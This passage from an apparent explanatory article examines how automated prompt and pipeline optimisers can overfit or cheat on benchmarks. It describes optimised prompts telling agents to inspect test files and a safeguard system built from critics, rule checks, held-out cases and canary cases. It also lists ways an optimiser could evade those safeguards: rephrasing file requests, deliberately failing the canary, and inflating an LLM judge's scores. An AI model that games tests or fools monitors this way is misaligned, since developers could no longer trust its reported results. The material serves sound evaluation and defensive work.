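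GEPA's prompt included an instruction to inspect a test script before starting one of the tasks, and RELAI-VCL's code searched for test files in several places. If the agent could read those files, doing so would help on new tasks too, so splitting the data by task wouldn't reveal that the improvement came from reading the tests.

### Safeguards inside the loop

A developer can also block bad changes while the optimiser is running. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it:

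1. A critic reads failed training cases and explains the cause, but may not write prompt text.
2. An optimiser drafts an edit from that explanation.
3. Ordinary code rejects the edit if it breaks a fixed rule.
4. An LLM judge reviews whether the edit is clear and likely to work on other cases.
5. A coordinator applies the edit, reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

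The rules in step 3 allow one new example and two changes to the instructions, or five when the critic has called for a larger restructuring. They also reject edits that tell the agent to open files or run commands, or that change the required output format. The judge can't overrule these checks. This order also saves money, because the code costs almost nothing to run, a review takes about ten thousand tokens, and a full rerun takes tens of millions.

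The judge has to separate useful domain rules from memorised answers. Wahi's test is whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a published standard, but not if the optimiser inferred it from three failed cases, even if the wording is identical.

For suites with at least 20 cases, PROCTOR holds out some cases at the start and never changes the split. The critic, optimiser and judge never receive these cases, and the coordinator receives only their overall pass rate. This pass rate only triggers a warning, so an edit that improves results on the training cases but worsens them on the held-out cases can still stay in the prompt.

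Each suite can also contain a canary case, which a pipeline cannot pass legitimately. For the question-answering pipeline, this could be a question whose stored answer is a made-up population figure. A pipeline that gives that figure has almost certainly seen the answers. The developer should keep the canary out of the training cases, because an optimiser that receives feedback on the failure may change the pipeline to pass the case.

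Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds of optimisation:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced a rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case | 1 |

Wahi counts each of these as a bad change prevented, which is too generous. The two edits with too many examples followed the optimiser's own instructions, which allowed three examples although the code allowed only one. The placeholder is the rubric that an early version of the system promoted. The six drops in pass rate are the most informative entries, because only running the pipeline showed that those edits were harmful.

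These safeguards also miss some failures. The code recognises only the phrases on its list, so it misses an edit that asks for a file in different words. A system could avoid detection by deliberately failing the canary while cheating on most cases. Most importantly, the final test is still the pass rate, which for some suites comes from an LLM judge. An edit that adds terms the judge scores highly could pass every mechanical check and then raise the pass rate.

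A judge can also have the wrong priorities. In one of Wahi's cases, an agent correctly reported that a contract had an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed the agent for not mentioning a stray semicolon. Wahi has no mechanical remedy for this.

### Improving the judge

Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the judge matched the reference rating exactly on 54 code directories, and its average error.

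| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each rating | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum ratings for back-end code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify its reasoning | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum ratings for a similar front-end fault | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reason before the rating | 51.9% | 0.57 |

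Four rounds of rewriting the rubric produced no improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric and made the judge write its reason before its rating. This order lets the judge use the reason to choose the rating, rather than only to justify a rating it has already given.

The change is easy to make and could plausibly help, but the evidence for it is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% amounts to five directories, and the gain over the original prompt is only three. The 51.9% is also the best result from six single runs, so part of the gain may be luck. A model supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so the improved judge's score may partly reflect agreement with another model.

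The same prompt had matched 80% of the human ratings on the 15 directories that Wahi used for tuning. If those are the 15 with human ratings in the full set, it matched the ratings for 12 of them and for only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. The different source of the ratings could also explain some of the drop, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

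Another approach is to train the judge's weights on people's written reasons. Hong and colleagues used a self-teacher, as SDPO does, and gave it a person's reason for preferring one response as privileged information. They compared this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that rewarded only correct verdicts. The table shows accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter model. The overall average covers two benchmarks that the judges had not trained on.

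| Training | Chat | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts only | 74.1% | 71.8% | 87.4% | 80.3% |
| Written reasons, all tokens | 76.7% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Written reasons, selected tokens | 80.5% | 79.2% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

Written reasons helped most when the judge had to decide which criterion mattered. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, and rewarding correct verdicts worked better on this benchmark. Training on every token left the overall average unchanged because the gains and losses cancelled out.

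The last version trained on only the 30% of tokens where seeing the reason had increased the model's certainty least. In one example, the judge was about to assess a story on its originality, and a reason about verifiable facts made it consider correctness and fidelity as well. Hong and colleagues think that training on such tokens teaches the judge to consider several relevant criteria instead of memorising one phrase. Training on a random 30% gave an average of 79.6%, so the choice of tokens mattered. But they compared different percentages on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, so part of the lead could come from picking the percentage that happened to score best (winner's curse).

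The judges also chose the best of eight pieces of creative writing. The best judge's selections beat reference responses 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judge trained only on verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 decided which responses won, so this test still depends on a language model's judgment.

### A checklist for a claimed result

1. Is there a score-only control, and does it differ from the main run in anything besides the feedback?
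2. Does feedback from the wrong examples work just as well?
3. Does the budget include critiques, reflection and failed runs, and does the improved pipeline cost more to use?
4. Could a test question share a problem, article or source with a training question?
5. How many test cases does the gain represent, and how many got worse?
6. How many candidates, settings and methods did the researchers try before choosing the one they report?
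7. Did they repeat the whole optimisation, or only the final evaluation?
8. Does the final comparison include the original pipeline and a simple prompt written by a person?
9. Do the optimised prompts or code contain copied answers, the names of test cases, or instructions to look for the tests?
10. Does the gain remain when people, hidden tests or an unrelated judge score the results?
11. Do the researchers sell or maintain the winning method, and has anyone else reproduced the result?
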